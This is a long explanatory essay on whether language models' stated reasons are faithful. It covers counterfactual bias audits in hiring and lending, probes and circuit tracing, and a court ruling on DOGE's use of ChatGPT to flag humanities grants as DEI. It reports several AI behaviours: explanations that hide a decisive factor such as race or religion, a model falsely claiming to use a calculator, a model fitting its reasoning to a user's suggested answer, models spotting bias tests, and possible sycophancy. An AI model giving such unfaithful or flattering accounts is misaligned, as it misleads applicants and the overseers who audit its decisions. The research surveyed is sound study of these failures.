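Other researchers change facts that people care about, because random adjectives rarely matter. MIT CSAIL's *When AIs explain themselves, how can we tell if they're lying?* describes a test by Katie Matton and colleagues. One model lists the main concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one of them changed. A second model then answers both versions. In one case, GPT-3.5 rated female nursing candidates above male ones even when the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, but it attributed its ratings to age, skills and traits. On medical questions, the models' explanations sometimes omitted evidence that had a large effect on the answer.

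*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models on real IT résumés, with the names changed to suggest a black or white, male or female applicant. The prompts warned the models against discrimination. Without realistic details, these warnings nearly eliminated the gaps in interview rates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points returned when the researchers added details such as the employer's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps always favoured black over white applicants and women over men. They persisted after the researchers removed phrases about diversity from one company's description.

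Karvonen and Marks then looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender. None of its chains of thought acknowledged either. With only 63 cases, the true rate of acknowledgement could be as high as about 5%, but an employer who read this reasoning to check for discrimination would have found no sign of it.

Removing names wouldn't have solved the problem. When the researchers added an alumni group to anonymous résumés, from either Morehouse College, which has mostly black students, or Emory University, which does not, the gaps appeared again. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,000 variants of 100 nameless résumés and found something similar in Singapore with languages, hobbies and volunteering. One model could identify an applicant's ethnicity almost perfectly from these details, mainly the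 languages.

The Singapore models favoured details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, so models do not always favour women and minorities. Asking for two or three sentences of reasons before the verdict did not reliably reduce the disparities, and sometimes increased them. In one of Karvonen and Marks's settings, reasoning first did remove the racial gap, but the gap returned when they told the model to accept only the top 10%. An employer therefore can't assume that asking a model for reasons first will make it fairer.

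### Searching for factors nobody suspected

Karvonen and Marks knew which facts to change because people have long worried about race and gender in hiring. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the choice. They look for what they call unverbalised biases. A feature of the input qualifies if it meets two conditions:

- Changing it shifts the model's decisions more often in one direction than in the other, by more than chance would explain.
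- The model cites it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

"Bias" here means any systematic shift in a model's decisions, fair or unfair, so "unverbalised factor" is a safer name. A model counts as having cited an applicant's religion if it writes that religion is "not a factor", but not if it only repeats the religion while summarising the file. Counting the denial is generous to the model, because religion could still have influenced the decision.

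The search goes through these steps:

1. A program sorts the files into ten groups of similar ones and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 files, but not the tested model's decisions, and suggests features that might matter.
2. Another model writes two versions of a file for each feature, one that strengthens it and one that weakens or removes it. A checking model rejects features whose rewrites changed too much else. It rejected 42% of them.
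3. The tested model decides the original files. If it already cites a feature in more than 30% of its responses, the search drops that feature.
4. The tested model decides the paired versions, starting with about 200 pairs and doubling the sample at each stage. The search drops a feature if the model cites it in more than 30% of the pairs with different decisions.
5. A statistical test compares the number of changes in each direction. Testing stops early if the evidence is already strong, or if the feature has less than a 1% chance of ever passing.

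Arcuschin and colleagues used this method to test seven models on 1,336 résumés for a job interview, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3, all of which now have stronger successors.

In the loan task, two versions of an application from Miguel Garcia differed only in one sentence about his religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing his debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern. It approved the other on the grounds that his creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It did not give religion as a reason in either case. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from the majority religion, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

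Another pair shows that a model can use the same fact to justify opposite decisions. Andre Thompson, a 55-year-old janitor, applied for a $115,486 loan to buy a motorcycle and reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 described this income as suspiciously high for a janitor, raised possible fraud and refused the loan. When it described him as African American, the model called the income strong and approved the loan. A reviewer who saw only one of these explanations would have little reason to object to it.

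The search produced 52 findings, some of which came from testing the same thing in different ways, with effects between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the race and ethnicity effects favoured minorities. The search also found factors that few auditors would have thought to test. QwQ-32B preferred job applicants who knew Spanish, although the job didn't call for it, and both Gemma models were more likely to approve loan applications written in formal English.

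Grok 4.1 Fast had fewer unverbalised factors than most models because it mentioned demographics so often. It sometimes cited them as a reason to admit a student, and in loan cases it tended to call them irrelevant. Either kind of mention removes a feature from the list of unverbalised factors, whether or not the feature influenced the decision. This again favours wordy models, and a correlational test would be a useful check on that advantage.

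To test the search, the researchers told one model to favour certain applicants and either hide this or admit it. The search caught 85% of the hidden preferences and correctly excluded all the admitted ones. But it can only find preferences that the suggesting model proposes. It also accepts any rewrite that passes the checking model, even though a new first name can suggest a different class or age as well as a different gender.

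### Counting the changed decisions

A single pair such as Thompson's proves little, because the model's responses were partly random and the researchers took only one for each version. The same application might have received a different decision on a second run. The evidence comes from comparing how often decisions changed in each direction across all the pairs, which McNemar's test does.

In an invented example, a model decides 2,500 loan applications twice, once with a certain sentence and once without it. It approves 150 of them only when the sentence is present and 90 only when it is absent. The other 2,260 get the same decision both times, so the test excludes them because they provide no evidence about the direction of the effect.

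If the sentence made no difference, each of the 240 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and about 120 would go each way. The test squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum:

(150 − 90)² / (150 + 90) = 3,600 / 240 = 15

Chance alone would produce a value of 15 or more about once in 9,000 tries. The effect is the difference of 60 divided by all 2,500 pairs, or 2.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 3.6 points.

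The search tests many features, and under the usual standard of one in 20, about five of every 100 features that have no effect would pass by luck. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the standard by the number of features tested. With 100 features, a result must have less than a one in 2,000 chance of arising by luck, and the invented example still meets that standard.

They report that only 35 of their 52 findings have confidence intervals that exclude zero, but the evidence is stronger than that count suggests. Their formula for the intervals appears to treat the two versions of each file as unrelated groups of applicants, which loses the precision gained by using the same file twice. For the religion finding, the formula gives an interval from 0.4 to 7 points, but by McNemar's test such a result would occur by chance about once in a million times.

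### Does every influence need a mention?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A model's answer comes from a vast number of small calculations, and any readable explanation must omit most of them. An explanation might therefore describe the model's reasoning accurately and still leave out the hint.

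They first reproduced the usual result: in three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not disclose a hint that had changed the answer. They then tested whether those chains of thought affected the answer. In one test, they gave a model the original question without the hint, along with the reasoning it had written after seeing the hint. This reasoning never mentioned the hint but still made the hinted answer more likely, so the hint had influenced the reasoning, which in turn influenced the answer.

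Zaman and Srivastava also asked for many explanations of the same answer. For one model and the professor hint, the chance that at least one explanation would disclose the hint rose to nearly 90% after 16 attempts. The other two models stayed below 50%, and more attempts barely helped when the hint was in metadata or a visual pattern. They admit that the model they used to detect disclosures was poor. Only 36% of the disclosures it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated some of the tests using only explanations with no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

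Their distinction matters to anyone studying how models work, because it means that reasoning which hides a hint may still contribute to the answer. It is less helpful to a refused applicant, who receives one explanation, not 16. An explanation can reasonably omit factors that made little difference. But a counterfactual test identifies cases where changing one factor changed the outcome, much as the Mt. Healthy test tries to do for a dismissed employee. Calling a letter incomplete doesn't make it more useful to the applicant if it omits that factor.

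### Using explanations to predict decisions

Mayne and colleagues offer a more encouraging reply. They reason that a faithful explanation should help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. Suppose a model decides that a patient does not have heart disease and cites the patient's age. A reader would expect a different answer for a patient of a different age. If the model gives the same answer, the explanation has misled the reader.

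Their test has an observer, itself a language model, predict a second decision from the first, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If an explanation raises prediction accuracy from 75% to 82%, it removes 7 of the 25 percentage points of error and scores 28%. A score of 100% means the explanation allows perfect prediction, and a negative score means it makes predictions worse.

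They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases in health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped predict its behaviour, with scores from 11% to 37%. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) cites a less encouraging finding from 2023 that people found models' explanations very convincing, but that how convincing they were did not correlate with how well they predicted behaviour.

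The cases in each pair were real records that differed in one or two features. Mayne and colleagues think changing only one fact is too simple, because a model may combine facts. For instance, age might matter only when cholesterol is high. And if two facts are each enough for a refusal, changing either one alone won't reverse it, so neither will appear to matter.

It is less clear that the explanations helped because the models had access to their own reasons. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. These replacements scored only 2 to 4 percentage points lower, providing roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of the predictive value therefore seems to come from having a sensible argument for the answer, whichever model wrote it. The remaining tenth suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that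 other models lack.

Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 considered a car that would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. It chose to go straight, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Cases like this, which suggest hidden prejudice, were not typical. In predictions of people's income, explanations misled most often when education or occupation changed, and no more often than usual when race or sex did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have difficulty describing how they use relevant facts, and that their explanations do not generally hide social bias.

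This reply is compatible with the hint experiments, because explanations can improve predictions across thousands of cases and still omit the one fact that decided a particular case. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their score describes the average case and may not give enough assurance where a single failure is serious.

### When the audit changes the result

Anyone who tests a model by changing one fact must also decide how to present the files and what to ask about them. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) studied how much those choices matter. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The applications in hiring, lending and medical triage were identical except for names that suggested different races and genders. The models rated applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates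 together.

None of Vohra and Ravikiran's 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference. In hiring, the models shortlisted applicants with black names 0.2 percentage points less often than those with white names. The interval runs from 0.5 points less often to 0.2 points more often, which excludes race effects of about 3 points like those Arcuschin and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and files, and Vohra and Ravikiran mostly turned the models' reasoning off and signalled race and gender only by name. So the newer result doesn't refute the older one, but we can't assume that the older effects persist in current models.

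Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The interval for the difference between the two includes zero, so order mattered about as much as race in this test, and perhaps more. An auditor who always listed one group first could report discrimination when the difference in rankings came only from the order.

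The models could also identify obvious tests. When four identical applications differed only in the candidates' names, the models ranked them all equal. In response to an open question about the purpose of such a request, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. But they also ranked candidates equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties may reflect identical qualifications. When the applications also varied in quality, the models mentioned being tested, without being asked, only 2% of the time. These less obvious tests are better evidence of how a model will treat real applicants.

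Vohra and Ravikiran nearly mistook a difference between applications for an effect of race, an error that a court would recognise. After they reworded the instructions, applicants with black names appeared to score 0.32 lower. But the two groups of names were on different applications, and more of the weak ones had black names. This comparison had lost the advantage of the method, which is that the files match. When the researchers compared the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01.

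### What an average proves about one person's file

The invented model described earlier is 2.4 percentage points more likely to approve a loan when a certain sentence is present. It refused a woman whose application lacked the sentence. The average difference shows that the sentence affects the model's decisions, but not that it affected hers, because the decision was the same with or without the sentence in 2,260 of the 2,500 pairs, about 90%.

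Suppose she learns that she is one of the 150 people whom the model approved only when the sentence was present. If the model's responses are partly random, she still can't be sure that the sentence decided her case. If the sentence never hurts anyone, the 90 people approved only without it got that result by chance, and chance probably produced about 90 of the 150 as well. Only about 60 approvals would then be due to the sentence, which gives her a 40% chance of being one of them. If there is no randomness, the sentence decided all 150 cases and also made the model reject 90 other people, but its average effect is the same.

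An average effect of zero doesn't show that the sentence had no influence either. If 120 decisions changed in each direction, McNemar's test would give zero, yet the sentence might have decided 240 cases. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found a similar pattern when language models summarized résumés for use in hiring. Differences between demographic groups disappeared, but changing only the name still changed individual candidates' scores, sometimes by a lot. An audit that compares group averages would miss this. If another model then ranks candidates from the summaries, nobody may be able to trace a low score back to the name.

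Running the woman's own file many times, with and without the sentence, gives better evidence. Suppose the model refuses it in 48 of 100 runs without the sentence and in 10 of 100 with it. Then at least 38 of every 48 refusals, or 79%, happened because the sentence was missing. Bürger and colleagues used the same reasoning to estimate how often a diagnosis depended on the patient's sex. For a court that decides on the balance of probabilities, this would be strong evidence that the woman would not have been refused had her file included the sentence.

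She can tell from her letter whether the bank disclosed this factor. But someone must rerun her file on the same version of the model, with the same instructions and settings, to find out whether the factor caused the refusal, and she will usually need the bank's cooperation for that.

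## Examining the decision process directly

Rerunning a case with one fact changed can show that the fact mattered, but not how the decision was made. Learning that requires examining the process itself. American courts rarely allow this when a person made the decision. Unless there is strong evidence of bad faith, they review an official's decision using the official's findings and the record, and don't let challengers question the official about their thinking. Researchers can examine a language model more directly, by recording its internal states while it decides and altering them to see what changes.

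### Why courts leave officials' minds alone

The rule comes from a dispute over livestock sales in Kansas City that reached the Supreme Court four times. In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture lowered the fees that market agencies could charge at the stockyards. The agencies sued, and a court held the disputed part of their fees, over half a million dollars, during the case. In 1938 the Supreme Court struck down the order for procedural defects. The Secretary took new evidence and in 1939 set the fees for the disputed years at the same level as the 1933 order.

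The agencies argued that he had ignored everything that happened after 1933. At the trial, their lawyers questioned him at length about his discussions with subordinates and how he had studied the record, which ran to 1,340 printed pages plus thousands of pages of exhibits. They stressed that he had disregarded an official's memorandum that favoured the agencies.

The fourth decision, the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morgan* (1941), upheld the new fees. Justice Frankfurter wrote that the Secretary "should never have been subjected to this examination". He reasoned that the Secretary had worked through the record much as a judge would, and that questioning a judge this way "would be destructive of judicial responsibility". He added that courts and agencies should respect each other's independence. The Court's job ended once it found that the Secretary had weighed the later conditions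 and still thought the old fees proper.

Courts still apply the rule strictly. In 2018 the Supreme Court stopped challengers from questioning Commerce Secretary Ross about the census, though it let them question other officials. *In re Musk* (2026) concerned the closure of USAID, the American foreign aid agency. Former staff and contractors claimed that Elon Musk had shut it down without a proper appointment, and wanted to question him and two other officials about who had made the decisions and when. The trial judge allowed the questioning because it was not about anyone's reasoning and the government's written answers were inadequate.

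A federal appeals court blocked the questioning by two votes to one. It held that, even for factual questions like these, challengers must show that a senior official has relevant first-hand knowledge that they cannot reasonably get elsewhere. The challengers still had other ways to seek the information and could ask again later. Judge Gregory dissented, citing the trial judge's finding that officials had given key orders orally and left no documents, so only their testimony could answer the questions.

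### Do the same grounds protect a model?

Respect for another public body is a weak reason to shield a model from examination. Congress had entrusted the fees to the Secretary, whereas a model holds no office and has no independence for a court to safeguard. The prospect of cross-examination might make a judge more timid, but reading a recording of a model's past run can't change how it behaved in that run. The agency may still object if an official used the model as a private adviser, because the model's internal states could reveal what the official was considering. A court might protect those states as it would a confidential staff memorandum.

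The burden of an inquiry is a stronger objection. The majority in *In re Musk* quoted an earlier ruling that courts should not interrupt senior officials' duties for information available elsewhere. Inspecting a model takes nobody away from government business, but it requires specialists, computing power and access to the model's internal numbers, which many companies keep private. A counterfactual test usually requires much less and may settle the dispute, so the court's preference for easier sources makes sense here too.

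Another reason for the rule is that an institution has no single mind. Frankfurter did not rely on this reason, but his case illustrates it. An examiner heard the evidence, officials gave advice, and several people held the office of Secretary over the years, so no single witness could explain the department's thinking. A model's computation is easier to locate, and a researcher with full access can record all of it, but it may not contain a single line of thought either. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic. On almost every prompt, they found several mechanisms working in parallel, sometimes competing.

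Inspection also has an advantage over questioning, because a researcher can examine a model's computation without relying on the model's account of it. The Secretary could only give his own account of his thinking, and people can be wrong about their own minds.

### Reading the answer before the model writes it

A model represents each word or piece of a word in a text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in a series of layers. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to predict something from these numbers, such as the answer the model will eventually give.

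Cox and colleagues built a simple probe for their yes-or-no tasks. They saved a model's activations just before it began its chain of thought. They averaged the activations separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. They scored each new question by how closely its activations pointed in that direction.

This invented example uses only two activations per file, while a real model has thousands. Files the model later refuses average (3, 1), and files it approves average (1, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the refusal direction, (2, −1). A new file's score is the cosine of the angle between its activations and this direction, which ranges from −1 to 1. A file at (4, 1) scores 0.76, so the probe predicts a refusal. A file at (1, 3) scores −0.14, so approval is more likely.

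The measure of success was the chance that a probe scores a random "yes" question higher than a random "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Across five small models, the probes reached at least 0.98 on spotting anachronisms and on judging social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic problems. Writing out the reasoning also generally improved accuracy most on logic problems. These results fit the truncation tests, in which answers to harder problems tended to form during the writing.

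In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues also used probes to follow an answer through the much longer reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They drew recall questions from a set of 5,280 in 57 subjects and science questions from a set of 198. Simple probes that read one word's activations did little better than chance, because no single word reliably carries the answer in a long text, so the researchers trained probes that learn which words to give more weight. They compared these probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had to identify the answer from the text alone.

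The probes showed the same pattern as forcing the models to answer early, so the finding does not depend on one method. These are their scores, where zero again means that the two accuracies rose at the same rate:

| | Recall questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

For 215 of 522 recall questions, the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer at least a 90% chance from start to finish. One question was about what people meant by the term "New World Order". DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction did not change.

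A probe can predict an answer with high confidence before the model reaches its final one. On a question about Python 3, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that would have been right for Python 2. At step 38 the model's reasoning text turned to the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. Anyone who treated the earlier reading as the decision would have missed the step that corrected it.

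On average, though, the later text added little. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, they cut the text for recall questions by 68%, and the probe's answers kept 97% of the original accuracy. On science questions, stopping at 80% confidence cut the text by half and also kept 97% of the accuracy.

### Information that is present but unused

A probe can show that a model's activations contain information, but the model may not use that information. A benefits file can give the applicant's nationality on every page without anyone relying on it. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) found this in three small models given hints about multiple-choice questions. In two of them, a probe could identify the hinted option at the end of the reasoning more than 86% of the time. It did well even when the model had chosen a different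 option.

They also trained probes to predict whether the hint had changed the answer, using cases where the text did not mention the hint. Before the model wrote anything, these probes did about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading the full chain of thought, and probes applied at the end did better. GPT-5 nano is a small model, so a stronger model might narrow the gap. The probes were also trained on examples that the researchers had labelled by running each question with and without the hint. For a single disputed decision, rerunning the file without the suspected factor would be simpler. A probe is more useful for screening thousands of decisions as a model makes them.

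To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers can change it. Cox and colleagues added their "yes" or "no" direction to the activations while the models wrote, a method called steering. This flipped answers more often than equally large pushes in random directions. One model was asked whether a sentence about Lionel Messi was plausible. Without steering, it gave a true premise and answered correctly. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and judged the sentence plausible. In other cases, the stated facts remained true but the conclusion no longer followed from them.

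The Messi example is a post-hoc rationalisation, since the researchers chose the answer and the model supplied a false claim to support it. But they kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so in some cases the steering may simply have made it write a different last word. Strong random steering also flipped up to about half the answers, probably because it disrupted the model so badly that it was answering at random. In the one reasoning model they tried, probes had some success at predicting answers, but steering rarely changed them.

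### Following the computation

Circuit tracing aims to show how a model gets from the input to the answer. Individual parts of a model often do several unrelated jobs, which makes them hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues dealt with this in five steps:

1. They trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model. It had 30 million features, few of them active at once, and many of these correspond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas.
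2. They ran a prompt and recorded which features were active.
3. They calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the next word, and drew the result as a network called an attribution graph.
4. They removed weak connections and grouped related features by hand.
5. They suppressed or replaced groups of features in the original model to check that its output changed as the graph predicted.

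The model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered Sacramento. The graph also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

They then traced three pieces of written reasoning. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it did work out the square root of 64. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

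The third problem required the model to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, but this time the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, when it is about 0.755. According to the graph, the model had divided 4 by 5 so that the multiplication would produce the user's answer. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model produced reasoning that led to those instead. In the square root problem, suggesting a wrong answer did not change the result.

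The definition of faithfulness in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* requires the prompt to influence the answer through the written reasoning, not around it. The cosine example seems to meet this requirement, since the user's suggestion determined the 0.8 that the model wrote down and then multiplied. This is awkward for the definition, because the reasoning presented a number chosen to fit the answer as the result of a calculation.

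Tracing covers only part of a computation. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The substitute model reproduces the original imperfectly. The method also doesn't trace why the model draws on one part of the text and not another, so it can't explain why the model used the suggested answer. The researchers already had a good idea of what they might find, but an auditor examining a refused loan application may not.

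Newer work applies the method to longer reasoning. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a graph for each written step. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected words to build a compact graph for each sentence.

### From a mechanism to a reason

Suppose an expert witness shows that a group of features, which the expert has labelled "postal code", made a model more likely to refuse a loan. The label is the expert's interpretation, based on texts that activate the features. A court would still have to ask what the features represent, because they might respond to flood risk, house prices or the racial make-up of an area, and the law treats these very differently. Cox and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own probes. They think the direction they found probably represents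 a general idea, such as "implausible", from which the answer follows in context.

A graph also can't show that a decision was justified. State Farm requires an agency to connect the facts to its choice, and a list of features and their strengths doesn't make that connection.

Internal evidence is more useful for disproving a stated reason. A court can do this without identifying the real reason, as in the census case. Similarly, evidence that a model divided the user's answer by 5 could refute an explanation that it calculated a cosine, even without a complete account of the model's computation.

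### Is the real reasoning internal?

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should treat a model's changing internal states as its reasoning and the text it writes as a partial view of those states. Wang compares this view with two rival explanations of why writing helps, the first being that the visible words do the reasoning and the second that the model benefits from extra computation in any form. As evidence for the second, Wang cites experiments in which meaningless filler preserved much of the benefit on some tasks.

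Wang's case for internal reasoning rests partly on probes that detect a model's answer before it appears in the text, but Wang calls evidence from probes alone only suggestive. Intervention studies are stronger evidence. In some, researchers improved a model's reasoning by adjusting a few internal features, without asking for a chain of thought. Extra computation alone doesn't explain why those particular features matter. Other systems can reason through internal states without writing out the steps. Wang admits that many of these studies did not give the competing methods equal amounts of computation, and presents the conclusion as a default that would fail if fairer experiments repeatedly showed that editing the text changes answers more than editing internal states does.

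Some evidence, however, suggests that a model's answer can take shape as it writes. Du and colleagues found written steps that sharply changed a model's chance of reaching its final answer. They also examined wrong answers to mathematics problems. With extended thinking turned off, models favoured their eventual answer from the start in only 1% to 3% of wrong responses. The share was 12.4% in the model tested with extended thinking on. Most of the errors therefore developed while the model was writing, so the text is an obvious place to look for them.

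A model's text and its internal states are also not fully separate, because the model works from its own text much as a clerk works from notes. Levy and colleagues, whom Du and colleagues cite, suggest treating a chain of thought as stored working state rather than as a message to a reader. On that view, the text can be essential to the decision and still explain it poorly.

Wang accepts that text can contain the reasoning when a system forces the answer to depend on that text. For example, an agency could build a benefits system in which the model writes a finding on each legal condition and an ordinary program applies the statute only to those findings. If the model found that an applicant's income was too high, that finding would cause the refusal, and the applicant could challenge it directly. But the model could still have reached the finding because of something it did not mention.

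## When officials adopt reasons written by a language model

When a public body uses a language model, an official often still signs the decision letter sent to the applicant, but the model may have written some or all of the reasons in it. Whether those reasons are the official's own depends on what the official and the model each did, and in what order.

### Drafting, recommending and deciding

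Suppose a city refuses a café owner's request to put tables on the pavement. The simplest way to involve a model is to have it draft the refusal letter. An officer reads the file, decides that the pavement is too narrow, and asks the model to write this up. If the letter gives only that reason, the explanation is still the officer's own, just as a speech written to a minister's instructions is the minister's. But the model may add that the tables would cause noise, which the officer never considered. If she signs anyway, the letter contains a reason that played no part in her decision. The contemporaneous-reasons rule doesn't exclude that reason, because it was in the letter from the first day.

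Alternatively, the model reads the file first and recommends refusal because the pavement is too narrow. The officer checks the plans, agrees and signs. A court would probably treat the model's reason as hers, as English courts do when a planning committee follows its officer's report. That is accurate only if she considered the recommendation. Even then, the reason can be faithful to her thinking but not to the model's process. The narrow pavement may be why she agreed, while the model recommended refusal because of the owner's surname. If she would have said yes without the recommendation, the surname changed the outcome without her knowing. The city could measure how much recommendations sway its officers by giving them similar files with and without a recommendation.

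Alternatively, the model makes the decision and another program sends the letter. The city is responsible for the result, and its managers have reasons for choosing this model and its instructions, but no person has a reason for refusing this particular café. The letter contains only the model's explanation of its own decision.

It can be hard to tell whether a model is recommending or deciding. An officer who signs 300 recommendations a day without opening the files formally adopts the model's reasons, but in practice the model makes the decisions. In 2026 a federal court in New York had to determine who had actually decided to cancel a large number of research grants, and on what grounds.

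### How two officials chose the grants to cancel

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) has funded American scholarship, museums and archives since 1965. Expert panels, staff and a council of mostly private citizens normally review a proposal before the chairperson decides. In the first three days of April 2025, the holders of more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, received termination notices bearing the name of the acting chair, Michael McDonald. Scholarly associations and writers sued in American Council of Learned Societies v. NEH and a companion case, and Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for them on 7 May 2026. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, she reconstructs how the grants were ended from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

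In January 2025 President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants for "diversity, equity, and inclusion", or DEI. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since the start of the Biden administration and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. In March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the president's executive office, took over the review. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or assessed humanities projects before joining the administration.

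Fox looked for more grants to cancel among those that the staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and explain its answer in fewer than 120 characters, or about 20 words. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither man read the grant applications. These are some of the answers:

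- A project to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses counted as DEI because it would give insight into Jewish thought.
- A history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building and waste rules also counted. ChatGPT's explanation summarised the project and added "#DEI".
- The restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany counted because it celebrated the city's Dutch colonial culture.
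- A discussion series on Chinese American veterans counted because it recognised their contributions. A programme in which veterans and others in West Texas would read war literature did not, because it "focuses on veterans".

The explanation for the plastics project repeats the description and adds the conclusion, so it isn't really a reason. The two veterans' projects are more revealing because, although they weren't identical, McMahon could find no difference that mattered except the veterans' ethnicity.

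Fox copied the explanations into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale", combined them with the staff's ratings and sent the lists to McDonald. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the explanations. He later testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing grants to end. When lawyers showed him some of the explanations, he agreed that they showed no connection to DEI.

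On 1 April McDonald emailed Fox asking him to spare the grants whose rationale made clear they had no DEI component. But he added, "Either way, as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff drafted the notices, typed McDonald's name where the signature goes, and sent them from an address outside the agency.

The notices gave different reasons from the spreadsheet. In one version, the NEH told grant holders that it was redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda" and cited an order to cut activities that no statute requires. That version did not mention DEI, so a historian of plastics would not have known that anyone had linked the project to diversity, or that the link was a hashtag.

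The lists marked 1,057 of the cancelled grants as DEI. McMahon found that DOGE cancelled the others because they dated from the Biden administration. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the plaintiffs also alleged that the government wanted the money for a planned "National Garden of American Heroes". McMahon's ruling did not depend on that claim.

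### Did ChatGPT supply what Fox wanted?

McMahon thought it "would hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that DOGE was looking for grounds to cancel grants, and had supplied those grounds to satisfy the user. Telling users what they seem to want is known as sycophancy. She based her view on how many of the explanations contained no reasoning, and did not cite any test of ChatGPT's behaviour.

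The question's wording could explain much of the result even if ChatGPT wasn't being sycophantic. Almost any humanities project relates "at all" to culture, identity or inclusion, especially if nobody has defined the term. ChatGPT also answered no for some grants, so it wasn't agreeing every time.

An expert could test these explanations by changing one thing at a time, much as researchers do with résumés. They could run the same descriptions in fresh sessions, once with a definition of DEI added, once without the words "at all", and once asking whether each grant was unrelated to DEI. If ChatGPT classified the plastics project as related under one wording and unrelated under the other, the wording would be producing the answer. If it classified grants as related more often after hundreds of similar requests in a single conversation, McMahon's suspicion would look stronger.

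Fox searched only for reasons to cancel grants. He testified that he used ChatGPT to bring out why a grant might relate to DEI, including on grants that the staff had already found to have no such connection. Someone who looks only for grounds to cancel will usually find some, as the Supreme Court observed in Flowers about questioning jurors. ChatGPT made this search much less work than doing it by hand, which would have required reading over a thousand descriptions and thinking of a rationale for each.

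### Whose reasons, and whose decision

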